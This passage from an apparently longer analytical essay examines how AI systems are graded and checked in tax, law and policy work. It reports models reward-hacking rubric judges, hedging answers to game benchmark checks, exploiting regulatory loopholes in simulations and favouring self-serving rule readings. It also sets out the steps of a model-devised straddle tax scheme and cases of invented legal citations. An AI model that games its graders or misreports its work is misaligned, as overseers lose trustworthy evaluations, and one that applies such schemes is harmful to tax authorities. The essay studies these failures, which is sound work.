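| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19% to 28% throughout | −0.31 |

With the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the reference judges' score levelled off. The medical model's score on HealthBench, an outside test, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by round 200, then fell to 0.277 by round 450 as its answers got worse. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. Versions of the model twice and more than four times as large showed the same growth in wrong credit under the weak judge.

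Most wrong credit came from loose reading. Of 53,447 cases, 36% involved an answer that met only part of a check, such as one that stated an exclusion but not its limit when the check required both. In 35%, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer had said it. In the other 29%, it accepted a statement on the right topic that didn't make the required claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound checks into separate ones might prevent many of the first kind.

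The wrong credit that remained with the strong judge is harder to interpret. Every judge makes some mistakes, and these will be overrepresented among newly credited checks even if the model isn't exploiting anything. GPT-OSS-120B also agreed with human experts about as well as the reference judges did, so it may have been right in some of the disputed cases. Growth in wrong credit during training is better evidence of hacking, and it appeared only with the weak judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce reward hacking, likewise looks for a widening gap between the training judge and a stronger one, because a constant bias in either judge can't widen it.

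Developers can't use the training score to decide when to stop, because it peaked at or near the end of every run. Calling three judges throughout training may also cost too much. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore devised a cheaper warning. They showed the model the rubric, collected its answers, and measured how much less likely the model was to write them without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing it. In all four runs, it stopped narrowing within 100 rounds of the peak in the reference judges' scores.

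Reward hacking persisted even with a strong judge because the rubrics were incomplete. After training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the reference judges preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers scored 1.1 points higher for completeness, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness. They were also nearly three times as long as the original model's.

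About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to things it should avoid, such as a false claim. It's much easier to list the facts a good answer needs than all the ways an answer can go wrong. HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to things to avoid, and the trained model's overall quality fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench's questions. This fits the explanation, but the questions also differed, and Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. They also ran each training set-up only once, and their reference judges are models that may share blind spots.

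These experiments were all in medicine and science, so extending their results to law or policy is an inference. Legal and policy rubrics take much the same form, and one model met 96% of the criteria on Harvey's legal tasks while making more than one material false statement per task. Written rules should help mainly by reducing credit given wrongly, since a judge can more easily tell whether a memo cites the correct section than whether it "weighs the risks", but they won't add checks that the rubric omits.

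### Hedged answers

A grader can be easy to game even when a task has one right answer. In July 2026, Bennett and colleagues found that models were raising their scores on APEX-Agents by giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer. The researchers call this scattergunning. It worked because the checks looked only for the right information, so adding wrong information didn't lower the score.

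Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance that a bank wants a valuation based on the median of similar companies and a 30% chance that it wants the mean. Giving only the median figure passes the check 60% of the time, and giving both passes it 90% of the time. The advantage is larger when a task requires passing several such checks. With four independent checks, the model would complete the task 13% of the time (0.6⁴) by giving one figure for each and 66% of the time (0.9⁴) by giving both. Giving both doesn't improve the model's judgment about which figure the bank wants, and the banker still has to work out which ones to use.

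Besides auditing the tasks, Mercor added a warning to the instructions not to hedge and a new judge that gives zero on any check where the model hedged, so the model in the example does best by choosing the median. Despite the warning, some older models received penalties of over 20%, while most of the newest received none.

The new judge also rejects more good work, because a note in brackets can look like a hedge. On a set of hand-labelled checks, its false-negative rate (how often it failed an answer that deserved to pass) was 8.0%, up from 5.3% for the old judge. If such errors were independent, a perfect answer to a four-check task would fail 28% of the time with the new judge, compared with 20% with the old one. The actual losses must be smaller, since the best model completes 95% of the consulting tasks. On a test with partial credit, a milder penalty would also work. If the model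 got half marks for giving a pair of answers that included the right one, it would earn 45% on average by hedging, less than the 60% it gets by giving a single answer.

Both penalties assume that one answer is right. A policy memo often should give a minister two options, and a grader that penalized this would encourage false certainty. If the outcome will eventually be known, a grader can require probabilities and apply the Brier score, which gives the model the best expected score when it reports its real confidence. Neither the penalties nor the Brier score works for questions that never get an answer.

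### Why precise rules invite avoidance

The old US rules on lease accounting show how a precise rule can encourage avoidance. Before 2019, a public company had to record a lease as a debt if the lease met any of several tests, such as having payments worth at least 90% of the asset's value. A company leasing a $1 million machine could often keep the debt off its balance sheet by agreeing to payments worth $890,000 instead of $900,000, which made its accounts look healthier even though it owed nearly as much. The current rules put most long leases on the balance sheet.

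Tax shelters are usually more elaborate. Planners combine several rules, complying with each, to create something like a deductible loss that nobody has really suffered. The authorities then close the loophole, and planners look for another. Natarajan (2026), in *Tax-slashing strategy popularized by largest hedge fund faces IRS crackdown*, reports signs that US authorities are preparing to act against a current strategy that helps wealthy people reduce the tax on their ordinary income.

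A vague standard is harder to plan around because nobody can be sure where the line is. US courts, for example, can disregard a transaction that lacks "economic substance", which broadly means that it has no real effect or purpose apart from saving tax. If a scheme saves *S* in tax and costs *C* to arrange, its expected gain is

*G* = *S* − *aq*(1 + *f*)*S* − *C*

where *a* is the chance that the tax office examines it, *q* is the chance that it then fails, and *f* is the penalty as a share of the tax. Take a scheme that would save $1 million, with a 50% chance of failing and a 20% penalty. If the tax office always examines such schemes, the expected gain before costs is $400,000. If it examines one in ten, the expected gain is $940,000. A vague standard therefore deters avoidance only if someone is likely to apply it.

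### A new tax scheme from a language model

Language models from 2024 could already devise tax schemes. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested two models on 36 known US schemes. They gave the models the legal texts, the client's circumstances and the goal behind each scheme, but none of its steps. A tax expert judged that OpenAI's o1-preview produced a working scheme in 11 cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7. One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new, as the researchers found no sign of it in court decisions, IRS documents or other sources.

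The scheme uses a common trust fund, which pools several clients' money, and a straddle, which is a pair of investments in which one gains what the other loses. Suppose the taxpayer owns 90% of the fund, and one half of the straddle gains $1 million while the other loses $1 million.

1. The fund sells the losing half, which gives the taxpayer $900,000 of the loss.
2. The other clients put in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 10%.
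3. Later in the same tax year, the fund sells the winning half, and the taxpayer reports only $100,000 of the gain.

The taxpayer now has a net loss of $800,000 to deduct, although the straddle as a whole lost nothing. Congress had limited what owners can deduct for the losing half of a straddle while they still hold the winning half. This scheme avoids that limit because the taxpayer sells both halves within the year.

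A grader that only checked each step against the provisions would approve the scheme, but a court might reject it. Blair-Stanek and colleagues distinguish "viable" arguments, which are reasonable enough that a taxpayer who discloses the scheme may avoid penalties, from correct arguments, which would succeed in court. They report no court test of the new scheme. They also asked the models for tax schemes, so the study doesn't show whether models would propose them unprompted.

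Models were much worse at recognising schemes that fail. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 schemes so that the scheme could not work. Claude Sonnet 4 still called 20 of them viable, and OpenAI's o3 called 12 viable. When three leading models graded whole schemes, their marks correlated with the expert's at only 0.30 to 0.48. An earlier model that graded single missing steps reached 0.89. A developer who used one of these models to reward clever tax planning would therefore also reward plans that don't work.

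### Experiments with loopholes

In *Posting Through the Singularity*, Shapiro (2026) suggests that machines can find loopholes before lawyers do because they take rules more seriously than the people who wrote them. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model rewarded only for results would find loopholes without being asked to. They built 72 simulated settings, including 32 based on real regulations with loopholes that authorities or companies later closed, and removed those fixes. A small open model then proposed strategies, and a second model simulated the consequences and scored them. After each successful exploit, the system added a rule against it.

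In one setting, an airline passenger earned a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. The model proposed booking a cheaper ticket to a city beyond the destination, getting off at the connection and skipping the last flight. It also advised the passenger to bring only hand luggage and keep their frequent-flyer account off the booking. This plan matched nine of the ten fixes on the researchers' list. The score measured only what the passenger wanted, so it did not discourage the model from defeating the purpose of the airline's rules.

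The trained model found 61% of the known loopholes in the real regulations, but the untrained model found 54% when it generated a large number of strategies. In the settings with invented worlds, the untrained model did better this way, finding 61% to the trained model's 52%. The benefits of training on the real regulations also carried over to the invented settings, which is better evidence that training matters. At its best, a model trained on the real regulations found over 15 percentage points more of the invented loopholes than a model trained directly on the invented settings. The model may have read about some of the well-known real loopholes, but that can't easily explain its success with invented ones.

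More rules and heavier penalties did not stop the reward hacking. Penalties up to 20 times as large delayed the first exploit, but the model still found most of the loopholes. In five settings, Liu and colleagues continued for 100 rounds, and new loopholes kept appearing. Later strategies often followed the wording of a new rule while keeping the scheme the rule was meant to stop. When asked to criticise its own strategies, the model flagged only 37% of the loopholes. These results support the argument that precise rules invite avoidance, though only in simulation. Liu and colleagues did not test a vague anti-abuse standard, so we don't know whether one would have worked better.

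Ambiguous wording also creates loopholes. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models tax rules that could be read in two ways. One rule sets a 30% rate for anyone who lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity, and a 10% rate for everyone else. An unmarried New Yorker who has donated owes 30% if the donation is enough by itself, and 10% if the rule covers only Texans. The researchers also swapped the rates to see whether models would change their reading to suit the client.

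The large commercial models leaned towards whichever reading gave the lower tax. This is weak evidence of gaming, because the same models mostly predicted that the government would want people to pay less, often arguing that high rates harm the economy. A card game with similar rules avoids this problem, because the models correctly predicted that their opponent would want them to score few points. They still leaned towards the reading that gave them more, though far from always. When the tax rule had only one possible result, the three commercial models followed it at least 98% of the time. Clear wording prevented them from reinterpreting the rule, but it would not prevent a company from arranging its affairs to fall just short of a threshold, as with the leases.

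### Choosing a reward

A developer can't prevent avoidance just by training a model against a vague standard. Vagueness deters taxpayers partly because they get few chances to learn how a court will react, but a model gets many more. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, the training judge marked about a million answers: 16 for each of 12,519 prompts, in each of five passes. With that much feedback, a model could learn what the judge accepts in practice, which would turn the vague standard into a set of unwritten rules.

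For tasks with settled answers, a program should compare the model's final result with the correct one. Training should reward a tax model for calculating the tax a client owes, because rewarding it for reducing the tax would recreate the airline passenger's incentives. The formal verifier that Heydari and Leowald propose suits this kind of target. Where the law leaves room for interpretation, the verifier can check only an argument's structure. Rewarding an argument for covering every required step would resemble the rubrics that mostly reward an answer for including particular items. A model could learn to mention every factor in a legal test without weighing any of them well.

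A reward based on legal answers can also punish legitimate discretion. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 a case about a car accident that earlier researchers had given to 61 US federal judges. Some versions used a rule that applied the law of the state where the accident happened. Others used a standard that applied the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the designers intended to mean the state where both parties lived. GPT-5 gave the intended answer every time, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. Posner and Saran point out that judges who gave a different answer under the standard may have been using the discretion it allows. Training on the intended answers would teach a model to treat that discretion as error.

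Work that depends on judgment therefore needs a rubric that penalizes false or contradictory statements, and the strongest judge the developer can afford. Judges not used in training should regularly compare new answers with older ones without using the rubric. If they start to prefer the older answers while the training score is still rising, the developer should stop training and revise the rubric.

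Vague standards are more useful for reviewing a model's outputs than for rewarding them. A tax expert could sample the highest-scoring plans and check whether each would make sense if it saved no tax. The expert's judgments don't feed directly into training, so the model has little opportunity to learn to satisfy them. If the expert finds a loophole, the developer has to change what the reward measures, because banning the particular wording or transaction may only lead the model to a variant.

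## Checking benchmark results against deployments

AI systems in ordinary use usually have no answer key like a benchmark's, so errors are counted only if someone notices them. The record of real deployments therefore depends heavily on who was checking. For each case, it helps to know what the system did, who found its errors, how they found them and how long that took.

### Tax returns and tax authorities

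Tax AI, which Thrive Holdings developed with OpenAI, processed about 7,000 US tax returns in the 2026 filing season. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) is the developers' own account. Accountants in the Crete network of more than 30 firms uploaded their clients' documents. The system extracted the figures and entered them into tax software, and the accountants corrected and approved each return before filing it. The developers report accuracy of "up to 97%", about a third less preparation time and about 50% more throughput. The last two figures are the same result, since staff who need a third less time per return can finish 1.5 times as many.

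*The AI ownership question*, on the accounting site CPA.com, describes the 97% as accuracy on individual fields. It therefore can't be compared directly with the benchmark results, where leading models working unaided completed about 40% of returns correctly. For whole returns, Srinivasan and colleagues track the share in which at least 75%, at least 90% or all of the fields are correct. At launch, a quarter of returns had at least 75% of their fields correct, and within six weeks 86% did. That is a low threshold, because a return with 40 fields could have ten wrong and still meet it.

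The answer key was the return that the accountant filed, so any mistake the accountant overlooked counted as correct. When an accountant changed a correct entry out of preference, the draft's entry could look like an error until someone examined the change. The accuracy figure therefore shows how closely the drafts matched the filed returns, which could still be wrong.

Accountants found the errors during their normal review, and the software recorded each correction. Repeated corrections might show, for example, that the system often missed the number of days a client had rented out a property at a fair price. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, then proposed a fix for engineers to review. The system took about six weeks to reach 90% precision (the share of its entries that were right) and 90% recall (the share of required entries it found) on rental properties.

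Srinivasan and colleagues don't report whether any errors surfaced after filing, and it is too early to know how many will. The IRS normally has three years to assess more tax, so in 2029 it could still be correcting returns filed in spring 2026. It can find missing income by comparing a return with the wages and interest that employers and banks report. But it usually can't tell that a client forgot to claim a deduction, so mistakes that make a client overpay may never be found.

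Tax authorities also use AI, often to decide whom to examine. In a trial covering nine departments, France's tax office ran image-recognition software on aerial photographs to find undeclared swimming pools, and by August 2022 it had found about 20,000. French press reports that year put the software's error rate at about 30%, partly because it misclassified solar panels as pools. A homeowner wrongly billed for a pool can easily prove that there isn't one.

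Errors in selection are harder for the person affected to see. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and the US Treasury estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, even though it doesn't record race. Each audit might still have reached the right figure. A taxpayer could dispute the bill but couldn't see the pattern, which researchers found only by analysing millions of returns.

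### Invented citations in court

Courts ought to be good at catching AI errors because every brief has an opponent who gains by discrediting it and a judge who can punish the lawyer. These checks worked quickly in *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023. Two lawyers suing an airline cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases and told the court so about two weeks later. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the two lawyers first defended the citations and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

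Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the most widely used count of such cases. His database listed 1,455 in mid-May 2026, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 on 23 November. The database covers only cases in which a court discussed the problem. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most involve people representing themselves. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had reached 100 suspected and confirmed British cases by October. Law360 Canada reports 111 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and March 2026 that flagged nonexistent cases. In 29, the court didn't establish whether AI was responsible.

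The worldwide numbers seem to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. He attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. Some of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. The database grew by 879 cases between mid-May and late November, but the quarterly figures account for only about 700 in that period, so some cases probably take months to reach him.

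Newer models were still citing cases incorrectly at the end of 2025. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The GPT-3.5 models invented or misidentified about 25% of the cases they cited. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which makes their citations more work to check.

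The errors in *United States v. Farris* (2026), a criminal appeal, were subtler because every authority was real. Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer, had a staff member upload documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which drafted a brief arguing that his client did not deserve a longer sentence for leading a drug operation. Howe then spent six hours adding to the draft. The Sixth Circuit found three quotations in the brief that don't appear in the sources cited for them. The brief also said the court had reversed a similar sentence increase in an earlier case, but the court had upheld that increase. It also relied on a case in which the defendant had conceded the leadership role that Howe's client was disputing.

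The judges discovered all this themselves when the file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", made them suspicious and they looked up the quotations. Howe's office had acquired CoCounsel in August 2025 and the court demanded an explanation on 23 February 2026, so the errors went unchallenged for at most about six months. On 3 April the court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, replaced him and ordered new briefs, which delayed his client's case. Renaming the file might have avoided the initial suspicion, but looking up the quotations would still have exposed the errors.

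Opposing lawyers often fail to notice even when a brief cites cases that don't exist. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes several examples. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, roughly half the cases in a brief either didn't exist or came from a different court than the one named, and the judges asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed. In *Landberg v. City of New York*, a lawsuit over a fall on a pavement, a brief contained at least three apparently fictitious cases and ten other misstatements of law. Neither defendant reported them. The city's lawyer explained that she had concentrated on the part of the brief that concerned the city.

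An opponent has a strong reason to check the citations that might decide the case, but little reason to check the rest. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, points out that many citations support minor, undisputed points, and that checking them all costs the client money. Even with software that checks citations in bulk, a lawyer has to confirm that each apparent fabrication isn't a typing error. The defendants in *Landberg* won without checking.

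Sometimes the judge misses invented cases too. Reason's *AI in Court* notes a California appeal in which one side's lawyer introduced nonexistent cases, the other side's lawyer overlooked them, and the trial court cited them in its order. The appeals court upheld the order anyway. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing lawyers often expose invented cases and judges sometimes do. There seems to be no count of how many each has found.

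Opposing lawyers can also miss some invented cases. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a mortgage dispute in which the lender's lawyers identified six in the borrower's opening brief. The borrower's lawyer called them formatting errors and then cited more, and the appeal papers eventually contained 23.

### New York's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in September 2023 to answer questions about running a business. This domain is fairly codified, since local law settles many of those questions. In March 2024, journalists from The Markup and THE CITY tested the chatbot and found that it told users that some illegal practices were allowed, such as employers taking a share of their workers' tips and landlords turning away tenants who pay with housing vouchers.

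The errors were exposed about six months after the chatbot's launch. A business owner who got a wrong answer had no particular reason to doubt it, and the workers and tenants it would harm weren't in the conversation. The following week, THE CITY (2024) found the chatbot still giving illegal advice, under a more prominent warning not to treat its answers as legal advice. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*, also reported that the city was leaving it online.

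By 2025 the city was claiming that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) disputes this. When the auditors calculated accuracy as a share of the questions users had asked, the city's data for August 2025 gave weekly rates between 84.8% and 92.7%. The chatbot's answers also varied when the auditors repeated a question. When asked about business rubbish, it first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer the second time. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response.

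The auditors and the city also reported user feedback differently. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated 70 of the replies, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported that 71% of the ratings were negative. The city preferred a figure of about 2.25%, which is roughly the number of negative ratings divided by the number of questions. Neither figure estimates the error rate, because annoyed users are more likely to leave a rating and users who were misled may be satisfied. The city could have estimated the error rate by having lawyers check a random sample of answers.

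In January 2026, nearly two years after the journalists' tests, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, decided to shut the chatbot down. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) quotes him saying it cost around half a million dollars. He was looking for savings in the city's budget, so the errors may not have been the only reason. The city had not yet set a date for removing it.

### Policy reports, consultations and foreign ministries

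The best-known failure in policy work also involved false references. In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a report that the consulting firm Deloitte had written for about A$440,000. It covered the system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a welfare-law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book outside her field that didn't exist. He went on to find up to 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a court judgment.

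The press reported his findings in August, and a corrected version of the report appeared in October. It disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o for part of the work, and Deloitte refunded the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, since a conclusion can be sound even if a reference cited for it is wrong. But the public discussion was almost entirely about the references, and nobody did a comparable review of whether the recommendations followed from the evidence.

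In September 2025, journalists found that a ten-year education plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador cited sources that don't exist. One was a film made up as an example in a university's guide to formatting references. As in the previous case, the errors could be found by checking whether the sources existed, without judging whether the plan was good for schools.

The UK government took a more systematic approach with Consult, a tool that sorts responses to public consultations. Its first live use, in 2025, was on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures such as fillers. The tool proposed a list of themes, officials revised it, and the tool then assigned themes to each response. Officials checked the assignments, and the agreement between them and the tool had an average F1 score of about 0.76. This score combines precision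 and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the tool and the officials each assign 100 themes and 76 of them match, F1 is 0.76. On the overlap measure used for the teachers' messages, the same level of agreement is about 0.61. The people who labelled those messages scored 0.52 with each other, but they had 72 labels to choose from and worked independently. Officials who review a theme that the tool has already assigned may be more likely to accept it than they would have been to choose it themselves. The government said the differences between the tool and the officials hardly affected the ranking of themes.

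Consult shows that a tool's performance on part of a judgment-heavy job can be measured before anyone relies on it. The measurement covers only the sorting of responses, and someone still has to decide what to do with them. The ranking of common themes can also stay stable even when the tool misses a rare but important objection, such as a safety problem that only three doctors mention. Those doctors would struggle to find out that the tool had put their answer under "other".

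Foreign ministries publish much less. *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, 2025), a Harvard Belfer Center paper by a former diplomat, lists uses such as drafting speeches, preparing briefings and testing negotiating arguments. The clearest examples are routine and come from consular work, the most codified part of a diplomat's job. Britain's Foreign Office has a tool that drafts replies to emails about lost passports and marriage documents, and officers then approve or edit the replies. Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced an AI-generated spokesperson, Victoria Shi, to deliver consular announcements, but human staff write the text.

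Slunkin gives no error rates for these tools. The nearest thing to a test is a 2023 anecdote in which Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador for cyberspace, compared ChatGPT's talking points with his department's and found them "qualitatively close enough to be scary." But talking points can sound alike and still commit a government to different things. If an AI briefing has ever been wrong about a rival's intentions, the people who used it may not know, because those intentions remain secret. If they do know, they probably can't say so publicly.

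### Who catches which errors

These cases suggest that in codified work, an opponent, a court or a tax office checks the result and finds substantive errors, while in policy work, outsiders catch false references but miss weak reasoning.

| Case | What the system did | What exposed the errors | Who found them | Time in use before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax AI | Drafted tax returns | Corrections during review | Accountants | Before filing; later errors unknown |
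| *Mata* | Researched case law | Cases that nobody could find | Opposing lawyers | About two weeks |
| *Farris* | Drafted an appeal brief | File name, then false quotations | Court | At most about six months |
| New York chatbot | Explained local law | Test questions | Journalists | About six months |
| Deloitte report | Helped write a policy review | A book that didn't exist | Academic | Several weeks |
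| Consult | Sorted consultation responses | Planned comparison | Officials | Before the results were used |

The pattern is only partly right about codified work. Written rules let a critic prove that an answer is wrong, but someone also needs a reason to check it. Courts have exposed invented cases and also misstatements of law, which are more substantive errors than any that critics established in the Deloitte report. But opposing lawyers missed the errors in *Landberg* and *Perez-Castillo*, and accountants, not the tax office, found the known errors in Tax AI's drafts. New York's chatbot had clear law to follow but no opponent, and its errors lasted longest.

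The few available cases fit the policy half better. The errors that outsiders caught were in the most codified part of an uncodified document, since whether a book exists has a definite answer. A critic who attacked a recommendation would have started a debate without settling it. Nobody exposed errors in the reasoning, but that doesn't prove there were any. Human consultants also write weak arguments, and nobody has compared how often those go unnoticed with how often an AI's do.

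Adversaries can help in policy work too. Opposition parties, campaigners and rival ministries have reasons to attack a government's analysis, and they can expose selective use of evidence as a good opposing lawyer would. But they have no court that can rule on the merits, so the government can keep its policy and call the criticism political.

### Errors that nobody detects

All of this evidence is open to a serious objection, which is that detected errors say nothing about how many go undetected. If *N* is the number of outputs, *p* the share with a serious error and *d* the share of those errors that someone detects, the number of known errors is

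*D* = *N* × *p* × *d*

Suppose lawyers file 100,000 briefs drafted with AI. If 1% contain false law and checkers find 90% of those, they will find 900 cases. They will also find 900 if 9% contain false law and they catch 10% of those. Charlotin's database can't distinguish between these situations, although he told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". A fall in *D* could likewise mean that models are inventing fewer cases or that their errors have become harder to see, as in *Farris*.

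The same problem affects comparisons between groups. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms responsible were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Small firms may make more of these errors because they have less time and fewer research subscriptions. Large firms may also make them but have junior staff who catch them before filing.

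Known cases do establish a minimum number of errors and show what kinds can get past a given check, so the objection goes too far in that respect. The California order shows that an invented case can get past opposing counsel and a trial judge. Liu and colleagues also ran a citation-checking agent on state supreme court briefs from before language models and found several errors, so not every error in a modern brief is an additional one caused by AI.

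Two independent checks can give a rough estimate of what both missed. If one checker finds *n*₁ errors, another finds *n*₂, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is

*N̂* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

Suppose an opposing lawyer finds 30 false citations in a set of briefs, a court clerk finds 20, and 12 of these are the same. The estimated total is 30 × 20 / 12 = 50. Together they found 38, so both missed about 12. Biologists use this method to count fish. It works only if all errors are about equally easy to find and the checkers don't influence each other, so it fails if the clerk reads the opposing lawyer's brief first. In practice, both checkers will tend to notice the blatant errors, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

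Courts could also recheck a random sample of old filings with software. In tests with planted errors, the agent that Liu and colleagues built on GPT-5 found 84.4% of the false citations, but its F1 score was only 55.0%, which implies that about six in ten of its alarms were false. Half of the test excerpts contained an error. Errors are rarer in real filings, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. The agent also found just 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because it lacked access to page numbers in commercial databases. A person would have to check each alarm, but the court could then estimate how often its filings contain errors.

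A government can use the same approach to check the references in its policy papers, but not the reasoning. The rate of undetected errors is therefore unknown in both kinds of work, but an organisation can usually measure it in codified work if it is willing to pay.

### When the encoded rule is wrong

A check against the rules in a system is only as reliable as those rules. Two welfare scandals, both from before governments used language models, show how badly such checks can fail.

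From 2016, Australia's welfare agency ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight. The agency divided each person's annual income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and treated any difference from the earnings they had reported as evidence of a debt, unless they could prove otherwise.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in half a year of work, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, when she earns nothing. Averaging her earnings over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system will calculate that the agency overpaid her by A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over the 13 fortnights. She owes nothing, but anyone who checks the arithmetic will get the same figure.

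Lawyers in the social services department advised in 2014 that this kind of averaging did not fit the legislation. Tribunal members began rejecting debts based on it in 2017, but the government did not appeal and the tribunal did not publish those decisions, so other people in the same position couldn't use them. The government did not concede that such a debt was unlawful until November 2019, when a case reached the Federal Court. By then it had claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The scheme continued for more than two years after the tribunal began rejecting these debts, which suggests that an organisation should track both whether appeals succeed and whether it changes the system afterwards.

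The Dutch tax administration, which also pays childcare benefits, treated those benefits as all or nothing. A parent who had received €9,000 but couldn't document €200 of her own share of the cost might have to repay all of it. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. Tens of thousands of families got into difficulty, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

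The administration also used a self-learning model to choose which claims to examine, and not having Dutch nationality could raise a claimant's risk score. The data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The model and the strict rule together did more harm than either would have alone, because families the model flagged were more likely to be checked and could then lose their whole benefit over one missing receipt.

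Both schemes did more harm because they applied the same rule to everyone. A formal verifier that checked debts against the averaging formula would have certified every Australian debt based on it. To catch the error in the formula, a reviewer had to compare it with the legislation or test it on people whose fortnightly payslips were available.

Comparing the Dutch rule with the law as the courts then read it would not have revealed a problem. Finding the problem required asking whether lawmakers could have intended the results, which takes judgment even in a highly codified field. A reviewer who had listed each repayment next to the fault that triggered it would have had good reason to ask that question.
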